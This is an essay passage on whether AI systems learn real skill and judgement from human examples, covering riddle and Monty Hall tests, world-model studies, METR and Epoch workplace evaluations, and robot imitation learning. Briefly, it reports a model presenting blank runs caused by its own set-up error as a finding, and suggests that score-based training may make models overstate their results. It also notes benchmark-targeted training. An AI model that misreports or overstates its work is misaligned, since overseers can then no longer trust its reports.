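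This is persuasive about how physicists learn to judge, but less so about what a model could do. A model with a search engine could look up the journal, the author's record and the pattern of citations, and published physics contains plenty of evidence about the standing of attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but answer that physicists would not accept a statistical measure of prominence in place of judgement, since it would exclude every radical idea at the start. Yet the physicists themselves used a measure of prominence when they considered whether they had heard of the author, though some acknowledged the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

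Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to a model, so the claim remains untested. A fair test would give a model fringe and mainstream papers written after its training ended, and compare its judgments with those of specialists.

### The Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

They did run an experiment on a related claim, that models seem to get smarter mainly because people have written more down. On their account, new knowledge starts in conversation, moves into uncertain early writing, and then becomes a published consensus. A model answers well once that consensus exists, or once its developers have corrected the model by hand. It should fail on a problem that nobody has yet discussed in print.

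The experiment uses the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two, and a contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, say C, to reveal a goat, and offers the contestant a switch to B. Door A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, as it did when the contestant picked it, so B now has a two-in-three chance and the contestant should switch. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later, models were answering the glass-door version correctly.

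Collins and Thorne invented a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had discussed. The rules and prizes are the same, but the doors are now boxes and the players have survived an apocalypse. In late April 2025 they asked 20 models, including ChatGPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1, whether the contestant should change boxes. All 20 advised switching. A few answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none addressed the possibility that it might alter what the contestant wanted.

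They also asked people, after explaining the original problem and its solution. They excluded four of the 14 replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because the respondents were absorbed in disputing the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, which gives milk and meat, than a car with no petrol. A survivor who wants the goat should keep box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing one.

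The contrast is striking, but the experiment was small and the comparison was uneven, because people who have just heard the original puzzle explained will naturally look for what has changed in the new one. Two of the ten people noticed the purpose of the game but wrongly thought that the remaining boxes had equal odds, whereas the models got the odds right and missed the purpose.

Collins and Thorne report in passing a result that counts against their explanation. After ChatGPT had learned to handle the glass doors, Collins tried opaque doors with goats that defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered perfectly. Probably no one had published a discussion of that version. They admit that how ChatGPT did this "remains a puzzle". They also predict that models will solve the apocalypse problem within a year or two, once people have discussed it in print. If that happens, it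 will do little to support their explanation, because anyone who thinks the models themselves are improving would predict the same.

Problems kept out of print make a better test. SimpleBench, created by Philip of the channel AI Explained, is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, kept private so that they cannot leak into training data. o1-preview scored 41.7%, and in November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* now lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, against 83.7% for a group of nine people. Published discussion of these questions cannot explain the rise, but discussion of similar tricks might, and so might deliberate training on them, which Collins and Thorne also allow for. Even so, a model that reads about some tricks and then answers new ones correctly has learned more than a list of answers.

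Mathematics also poses a problem for Collins and Thorne's conclusion that models fail as soon as new kinds of question arise. Georgescu and Narayanamurti mention that language models have solved some of the famous problems collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Collins and Thorne would attribute this to the nature of the field, since they expect machines to contribute where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving puzzles that are already defined.

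### When a familiar answer gets in the way

A model can fail because too much has been written about a problem, as well as too little. It may give the standard answer to a famous puzzle even when a small change has made that answer absurd. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, a term from machine-learning research, and they borrow two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat into a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat was alive a day later. It answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. Asked how a farmer and one goat could cross a river in a boat that held them both, it gave a series of crossings suited to the old puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage.

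Later models still do this, though unevenly. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5% and 80.5%. When a model could recite a riddle from memory, it was more likely to solve the original and more likely to get the altered version wrong.

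That is good evidence for overshadowing, but the models differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave the altered riddles the plain answer they needed, and got 91% right across both kinds. None of the models used the extended reasoning that many now offer, in which they write out their working at length before replying.

Reasoning of this kind helps with some problems. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models with and without it on probability problems. Average accuracy was 96% on textbook exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, where the models generally did better when they reasoned first. One problem was another Monty Hall variant, in which the doors hide a car and two sheep, and a billionaire will pay a large sum for one of the sheep. The contestant can tell the two sheep apart, but the host cannot. The host picks at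 random from the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and opens one to reveal the ordinary sheep. If the contestant first picked the valuable sheep, the host had to open that door. If the contestant picked the car, the host would have opened it only half the time. Keeping the first choice is therefore twice as likely as switching to win the valuable sheep, but several models gave the standard Monty Hall answer and switched.

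Extended reasoning made less difference on common sense. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked 100 questions such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, the later GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and the best model scored 80.3%. Extended reasoning added only about three points to each of the two newer models Tang tried it on. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found that, by November 2026, 72 of 75 ordinary riddles could be solved by at least one of nine models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The riddles that none of the models solved tended to hide information in their presentation. None of the 75 riddles had been altered to mislead, however, so the result does not show that overshadowing has gone.

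Models trained on much the same public writing differ greatly in how often a familiar answer misleads them, so the writing alone cannot explain these errors. This overshadowing therefore does not prove that text contains only stated answers.

### Advice in the laboratory

Laboratory work shows the limits of written description more clearly. By 2025 the leading models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. They also helped novices with tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models answered more than 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet.

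Results were different for hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, for eight weeks and without human guidance. Only 5.2% of participants with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

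Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text does, as Polanyi would have expected. But the models also made factual mistakes that novices may not have known enough to notice, so some of the shortfall was in technical knowledge. The researchers had expected one basic technique to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models mastered it without a mentor.

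The trial measured how much a model can pass on to a beginner through advice, not how much it knows. Even an excellent cook would have trouble helping a novice save a sauce over the phone.

### Recording work as people do it

If text omits a skill because people use it without writing, developers can record them using it. They now collect recordings of screens, mouse clicks and keystrokes to train programs that operate computers. To train robots, they collect video of people doing manual work and demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. A network can learn from these performances rather than from a description, so the worker does not have to explain anything.

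A screen recording can preserve what a finished document leaves out, such as the wrong menu someone opened and closed, or the paragraph they wrote and deleted. Georgescu and Narayanamurti want laboratories to keep more of this information in electronic notebooks, from which AI tools could compile guides to common failures. They also favour filming experimental procedures, which one scientific journal already publishes as videos. But a film of someone's hands does not record how hard they pressed, and Georgescu and Narayanamurti remark that anyone who has tried to learn home repairs from YouTube knows that watching is not doing. They expect robots will have to practise in the laboratory, as doctoral students do.

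Speech is easier to capture, and Collins and Thorne think it holds the knowledge that models lack. They accept that a model might one day acquire a scientific community's understanding from its conversations, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. Like Collins, it would still lack the general training in physics that the members had before they joined. They worry more about speech collected without regard to who is speaking. Scientists control whose views count by keeping their groups small and their boundaries firm. A developer who trained a model on vast amounts of recorded talk would have no such control, and could not correct it all afterwards.

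Recording work can also change it. At the software firm, the best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats, which were also used to train the assistant further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant during their study, but they warn that it may become worse at new problems if the best agents stop composing their own replies. The agents' bonuses depended on targets such as chats handled per hour, and the researchers suggest that firms may need to pay people for the examples they provide.

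## Do networks trained on examples learn the skill or its surface regularities?

A network trained on good examples, such as recordings of skilled work, may still learn something other than the skill, because more than one rule often fits the same examples. The horse recogniser, for instance, relied on watermarks. The clearest experiments use small worlds such as a street grid or a board game, where researchers know exactly what there is to learn and can train a network on examples alone.

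### Taxi routes without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network could learn the layout of Manhattan's 4,580 intersections from directions, without seeing a map. They computed routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a string of compass directions. They then trained networks built like GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next direction.

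The network trained on shortest routes did very well at first. For pairs of start and destination that were not in its training data, it produced a legal route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers could also identify the current intersection from the network's internal activity in 91% of cases.

Then they introduced detours. At random points they replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as a road closure would, and let it continue. A route to the destination always remained. They did the same with a network trained on routes that allowed for varying traffic, and with one trained on random wandering through the city. The table gives the share of journeys that reached the destination using only legal turns.

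| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on routes with varying traffic | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training set averaged about 40 directions each. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of journeys that long include at least one detour, and about 30% of the first network's journeys failed. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make most of the affected journeys fail, which means the network did badly on the test of recovery from a disturbance.

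Another measurement suggests why. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead, a network that had learned the map would allow the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 for this and the random-wandering network 0.50. In Davies's terms, neither reliably had one common mechanism for one place. When the researchers drew the map that the random-wandering network's directions implied, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips do not explain these faults.

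Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to show how easily a simpler test can miss such problems. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it doesn't track the board.

The network trained on random wandering handled detours far better than the one trained on shortest routes. It was also larger and had been trained on about 30 times as many routes, so either difference could have contributed. But the network trained on varying traffic was as large as the random-wandering network and had been trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route network. Variety in the examples therefore probably mattered more than network size or the number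 of examples. The researchers found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games broke down as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificial games kept making legal moves almost without fault.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to pass on a skill by recording experts. Experts seldom get into the trouble that beginners do, so recordings of their best work contain few examples of getting out of it. Polanyi's apprentice has less of this problem, because the apprentice makes mistakes and the master is there to correct them. Random wandering has the opposite drawback, since it teaches a network where the streets go but contains no examples of choosing a good route.

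### Orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues turned from streets to planets. They trained a network on orbits until it predicted the paths of planets accurately. They then tested what it had learned by looking at how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. Newton explained orbits by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and the distance between them:

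force = G × mass₁ × mass₂ ÷ distance²

G is a constant. If the network's predictions had rested on something like this law, it should have quickly learned to predict the forces on a planet. Instead its force predictions were wrong, and when the researchers used a program to find a formula that fitted them, the result was nonsensical. More data does not seem to help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study of the cause, reports that gravitational forces did not appear in the network's internal activity even after training on 20 billion tokens, the small units into which a network's data is divided.

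How much this counts against the network depends on what skill it was supposed to have. Polanyi's cyclist does not know the formula for balance and would probably be poor at estimating the forces on a bicycle, yet can ride. Johannes Kepler accurately described the shapes of the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law may similarly have a real but narrow skill without having a theory.

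This lack matters in practice, though. Networks that did better on this kind of probe also did better when the researchers trained them further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying structure. The orbit study is therefore relevant to whether a system can handle cases unlike its examples, particularly new questions about a familiar subject.

### Right definitions and wrong uses

Streets and planets are simple compared with what language models learn. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in models' grasp of concepts. They named it after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They used what they call keystone questions, which a person could normally answer only by understanding the concept. Examiners use questions like these instead of testing every possible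 application of a concept, because a student who gets a few well-chosen questions right can usually manage the rest.

Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A model might explain, for example, that the first and third lines of a verse should rhyme, and then write a verse in which they do not. The researchers describe such failures as pervasive and conclude that good results on tests designed for people may not show that a model understands the subject.

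In Oakeshott's terms, this pattern is technical knowledge without practical knowledge. A novice who has learned cookery from a book can explain what it means to fold in egg whites and still beat the air out of them. Ryle's stupid chess player could likewise state his maxims but not apply them well. The pattern is most relevant to the test of whether a machine can tell when a rule applies.

A language model differs from the novice, who has learned a definition but hardly begun to practise, because its training text contains many definitions and many uses of the same words. Defining a term is itself something people do in writing, so a network can learn to do it well from examples without learning to apply the term equally well. On this reading, the model has learned both practices but is better at defining terms than at applying them, and an examiner who tests only definitions will overrate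 it.

### How a network can outplay its teachers

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks on records of chess games by weak players. With the right settings, the networks beat the players whose games they had learned from. If the networks had only copied the surface of their examples, one would expect them to play about as well as those players, or slightly worse.

The explanation resembles a vote. Suppose that each player finds the right move 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Three players who decide by majority are right if all three find the move or if exactly two do:

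0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, although no member is right more than 60% of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The players make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, while votes for the right move add up.

A network trained to predict moves takes this vote by assigning a probability to each possible move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% split equally among six bad ones. A network that has learned these proportions and picks moves accordingly will also be right 40% of the time. But its users can make it favour the most likely moves by lowering a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The network plays the right move 73%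 of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 98% of the time at 0.25. The trained networks surpassed their teachers when the temperature was low.

Voting does not remove errors that the players share. Suppose that two-thirds of positions are straightforward, and 80% of players find the right move in them. The other third contain a trap that catches 80% of players. The average player is still right 60% of the time, as before, but a majority of 11 is now right only about 66% of the time. Adding more voters cannot raise this above two-thirds, because most players make the same mistake in the remaining positions. A network that always chooses the move players are most likely to make will fall into every one of these traps, even though one player in five avoids them.

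Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to removing errors and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning. The network could have improved using only what at least one of its teachers already knew.

A chess network trained on human games does more than pick the most common human move in each position. Most middle-game positions have never occurred before, so the network has to pool the moves that people made in other positions, and this works only if it groups positions that call for similar moves. Dreyfus doubted that examples could teach a network which similarities matter. In chess, at least, the examples were enough for the network to play better than the people who supplied them. The network passed a fair test of handling new cases, although it might not handle a change in the rules.

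### Long tasks and poor judgement in late 2026

These experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards, or language models that are now several generations old. The evaluation group METR tracks the leading models by measuring their time horizons. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled people to do tasks, record how long they take, and fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time, not the model's own working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

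The horizon has grown very fast. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results had the horizon doubling every four months, and an update in November added tasks that take people far longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who produced the update, describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%,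 but individual horizon estimates could be off by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction.

Storing examples could not produce this, since a task that takes a person several hours involves many steps and many unexpected errors to correct. But METR's older tasks, which are mostly in software, leave out much of what Oakeshott meant by practical knowledge. METR makes them self-contained so that they are fair to both people and machines, and compares the results with what a new employee or a freelancer could do. It notes that most real work also draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and "tacit knowledge". It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

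The November update also included tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested working judgement more directly by having models do its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October round, in which the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

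GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher who saw so many blanks would first suspect the set-up. GPT-6 Astra did not catch its mistake, which is what Ryle expected of someone who has been drilled but not trained.

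The other failure concerned style. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one. The model crammed in too much information, whereas an Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart. In general, models did worse when they had to pick up patterns from examples or use judgement than when the task was clearly defined. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article after looking at previous ones. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds and still thought it would be easier to start again.

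A handful of examples in a prompt does not change the model's weights, as training would, and is much less than an apprentice would get. The newsletter's author partly blamed the model's lack of information about his preferences, and a new colleague might also have needed more than forty comments. But the designer's advantage probably comes from having worked at Epoch, and Oakeshott would have said that people acquire such knowledge this way.

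In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its combined index of benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye say such gaps arise partly because benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

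These weaknesses may not last. Epoch expects models to reach its standard on more tasks as they improve, and it had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rising scores on freelance projects such as architectural drawings and animations, where human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best AI system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test was new, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

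The mistakes also change as models get stronger. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks on which weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources. The best model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks. An employer who checked the stronger models' work only superficially could easily accept it.

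### Examples or trial and error?

Results from current models are weak evidence of what models learn from examples, because developers also train these models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a programming problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training makes the successful approaches more likely. When such a model finishes a long programming task, it may be using what it learned from human code or what it learned from its own attempts. The same doubt applies to AI's recent successes in mathematics.

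It is also hard to tell whether a model's failures come from learning from human examples. Reinforcement learning is hardest to use where nobody can check the answer quickly, as in choosing a research question or designing a clear chart. Models may be weak at these tasks because human examples do not convey judgement, or because the models have had little practice at them. Training against a score, rather than human examples, could also have taught a model to present its results too confidently.

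Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have used reinforcement learning heavily. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, which models take without external tools, in a set-up that has not been a focus of such training. This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning caused much of the recent improvement. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before models began to reason at length, so it could easily have missed a change.

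A direct comparison would train one copy of a pretrained network on recordings of experts doing a task and let a second copy practise the same task against a score. Researchers would then change a rule or force an unexpected step on both, as Vafa and colleagues did with their detours. If the copy that practised recovered and the other did not, the critics would be right that watching experts is not enough, although the successful copy would have learned from a score rather than from a master.

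## Can robots learn bodily skill from human demonstrations?

Many of the critics' examples, such as cooking and cycling, are bodily skills. Robots that learn from recordings of people at work can now fold shirts and make espresso. They do much worse in unfamiliar places and on tasks they have no examples of, and their best results come partly from later practice by trial and error.

### Recording and copying a movement

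Developers often record demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer stores the movements. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a two-armed system that costs less than $20,000. The operator moves a pair of "leader" arms by hand, and a pair of "follower" arms mirrors them. The system is precise enough for tasks such as threading a cable tie or slotting in a battery.

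During a demonstration, the computer repeatedly saves the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the command that the operator's movement sent to the joints. At 50 readings a second, a 20-second demonstration yields 1,000 examples of a situation paired with what a skilled person did in it. Training resembles the pretraining of a language model, with joint commands in place of words. The network receives the images and joint positions from one moment and learns to predict the command that followed. Roboticists call the trained network a policy and the method behaviour cloning, which is the simplest form of imitation learning.

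Small errors can build up as a policy runs. To limit this, Zhao and colleagues trained their network to predict a short sequence of movements, known as an action chunk, instead of a single command. Recent policies still work this way. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that predicts 50 steps at a time, or one second of movement on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and the policy then predicts again from new camera images.

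People also do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup to the left and half to the right, a network that averages their movements will knock the cup over. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) addressed this problem with a technique from image generators. The policy starts with random movements and refines them in several passes into one plausible sequence, so it can go left or right instead of averaging the two. Across 15 tasks, mostly standard tests for robot learning, it improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9%.

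### How small errors add up

A robot's mistake makes its next movement harder, whereas a language model answering a list of unrelated questions can get one wrong without making the next one harder. If the robot's hand ends up two centimetres too far to the left, the cameras show a scene that the demonstrations may not include, and another mistake becomes more likely. The same problem affected the taxi-route networks after a detour.

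Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this drift can get. They consider a task of T steps, with a loss of at most 1 per step, and a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert's demonstrations cover.

1. The policy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε.
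2. A mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case it then goes wrong at every remaining step, which costs at most T.
3. The expected extra cost, compared with the expert's, is therefore no more than T × ε × T, or εT².

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises it to 40. Many policies will do better, but Ross and colleagues show that on some tasks the total error does grow with the square of the task's length.

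Their remedy is to collect examples from the learner's own attempts. The developers train a policy on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken there. The developers add these examples to the rest, train again, and repeat. If the resulting policy errs with probability ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes:

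extra cost ≤ u × ε × T

Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for the same task falls from 10 to 0.1. This method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario.

The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes. An expert can soon straighten a car that has drifted towards the kerb, so u stays small. When recovery is impossible, as with a dropped glass, u can be as large as T, which removes the advantage. The error rate may also be higher than before, because a learner's mistakes are more varied than an expert's smooth performance and harder to learn from. The expert also has to keep returning, since the number of rounds needed grows with the length of the task.

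Nyíri's memory of learning to cycle by falling off fits this analysis well. A recording of a good cyclist contains mostly small leans, so someone who had only copied it would not know how to handle a large one. Falling off provides experience of large leans. But Nyíri found out from the result what he should have done at each wobble, as in reinforcement learning; no expert told him. The method of Ross and colleagues is closer to apprenticeship, because an expert corrects the pupil's own attempts. The mathematics supports the critics' view that a learner needs practice as well as good examples, but it gives no reason to think that the correction must come from a master.

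### Why a movement is harder to copy than a chess move

A network that copies chess players can choose exactly the move they chose, but a robot arm can only come close to the angle that the operator used, so it is slightly wrong at almost every step. These errors matter if they grow rather than shrink. A deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches almost 12 centimetres after 50 steps, which is one second on a robot that acts 50 times a second.

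Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even on a stable system, one that settles by itself after a disturbance. The proof covers policies that always respond to a situation in the same way and respond similarly to similar situations. It uses two machines whose expert demonstrations are too alike for the learner to tell which machine it is controlling. Imitating the expert requires active corrections, and any corrections the learner adopts will destabilise one of the two machines. Better training cannot solve this problem, because the demonstrations lack the necessary information. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually did better than every policy that had learned from the expert.

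In the same simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain copying, and predicting chunks of four or eight movements reduced the drift further. The reduced drift is a second reason to use these methods, which developers had mostly justified by pointing to the variety in how people do things.

A slow-moving bicycle is unstable, and Simchowitz and colleagues find that no method of learning from demonstrations alone can always keep errors from growing exponentially on unstable systems. They also find that plain copying works well if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the states around the expert's usual path. A learner may therefore benefit more from a recording of a rider who wobbles and recovers than from one of a rider who never wobbles.

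### Results in 2026

Physical Intelligence and its rival Generalist have both reported high success rates. According to Physical Intelligence, its π0.5 policy of April 2025 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The policy had learned from about 400 hours of recordings from the same kind of mobile robot, as well as from data from other robots and the web. It succeeded 83% of the time when the test resembled its training. The variety of the training data affected how well it performed. When the developers left out recordings of stationary robots in many other homes, the share of instructions it followed correctly fell from 86% to 66%.

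Its successor, π0.7, often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, such as making espresso or peeling vegetables. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. When the developers had it fold shirts with a large, heavy pair of arms for which they had no laundry recordings, it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded shirts with those arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time. In the laundry recordings, which used a smaller robot, operators often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth. π0.7 used a vertical grip, which suited the larger arms better, so it had not merely copied the operators' movements. Ai and colleagues admit, though, that with so much training data they cannot always tell which tasks are really new.

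Generalist has collected far more data, and most of it does not involve robots. It trained a policy called GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore during everyday activities. GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each new task. Generalist reports that GEN-1 reached 99% success on several simple tasks, such as folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. Its previous model had averaged 64%, and networks without the initial training had averaged 19%. GEN-1 could also recover from some accidents. When something knocked a washer out of position in its grip, it might put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand.

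A later version can learn from a single example. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration of three to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights, the policy succeeded 59% of the time. Brief training on five minutes of examples raised this to 83%. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the policy used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. The developers found no such use of a dustpan in the training data. They remark that showing someone how to fit two Lego bricks together is far easier than explaining it, which is close to Polanyi's point about skills.

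These results come from robots' own practice as well as from human examples. Physical Intelligence compares a robot to an athlete, who needs practice to master a sport. If a robot picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle, it may fail several seconds later when it tries to insert the holder. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises against a score, can reveal that the grip was the mistake. π0.7 learned partly from recordings of earlier policies that had practised in this way, and it did worse on espresso, laundry and box-building when the developers left out recordings of robots working on their own. GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning, which helped it work faster than its demonstrators.

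Failed attempts were also useful. The developers of π0.7 labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes, then prompted the trained policy for fast, top-quality work without mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, adding poorer recordings improved a policy trained with these labels but could worsen one trained without them. Experts seldom get into trouble, so clumsy recordings help by supplying examples of it, and the labels mark which parts the policy should not imitate.

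### An outside test

Companies choose which tasks to report, so independent tests matter. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Some of the researchers had helped build one of the five, MolmoAct2. The tests did not include π0.7 or GEN-1.

In one part of the study, each policy received 100 teleoperated demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times. There were five tasks for each type of robot.

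| Robot | Most successful policy | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost single arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82% |
| Research-grade single arm | π0.5 | 84% |
| Pair of arms | π0.5 | 94% |
| Walking humanoid | None completed a task | 0% |

This is the clearest evidence that policies can learn manual skills by copying people, because the final training used only demonstrations. But the researchers recorded the demonstrations on the same robot and at the same site as the test, so only details such as the positions of objects changed. Even then, the policies could fail at the last step. When closing a laptop, π0.5 brought the lid nearly shut in all 25 attempts but closed it fully in only 17.

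In the other part, staff at each site made up tasks using whatever objects they had, and the policies had no examples of these tasks. No policy succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking or opening things. Success averaged 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest and 0.4% on those rated hardest. General-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were also tested. In 901 direct comparisons with the specialised robot policies, they made more progress 394 times and less 265 times. Knowing what to do may therefore help an untrained robot about as much as practising the movements, though neither was enough to finish most tasks.

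The gap between these scores and π0.7's 60–80% on new tasks may come partly from the policies tested and partly from who chose the tasks. Robots already do paid work in more predictable settings. In a customer account published by Physical Intelligence, a company that uses Physical Intelligence's policies to pack orders reports rising success rates, but it still employs a remote team to step in.

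### The missing sense of touch

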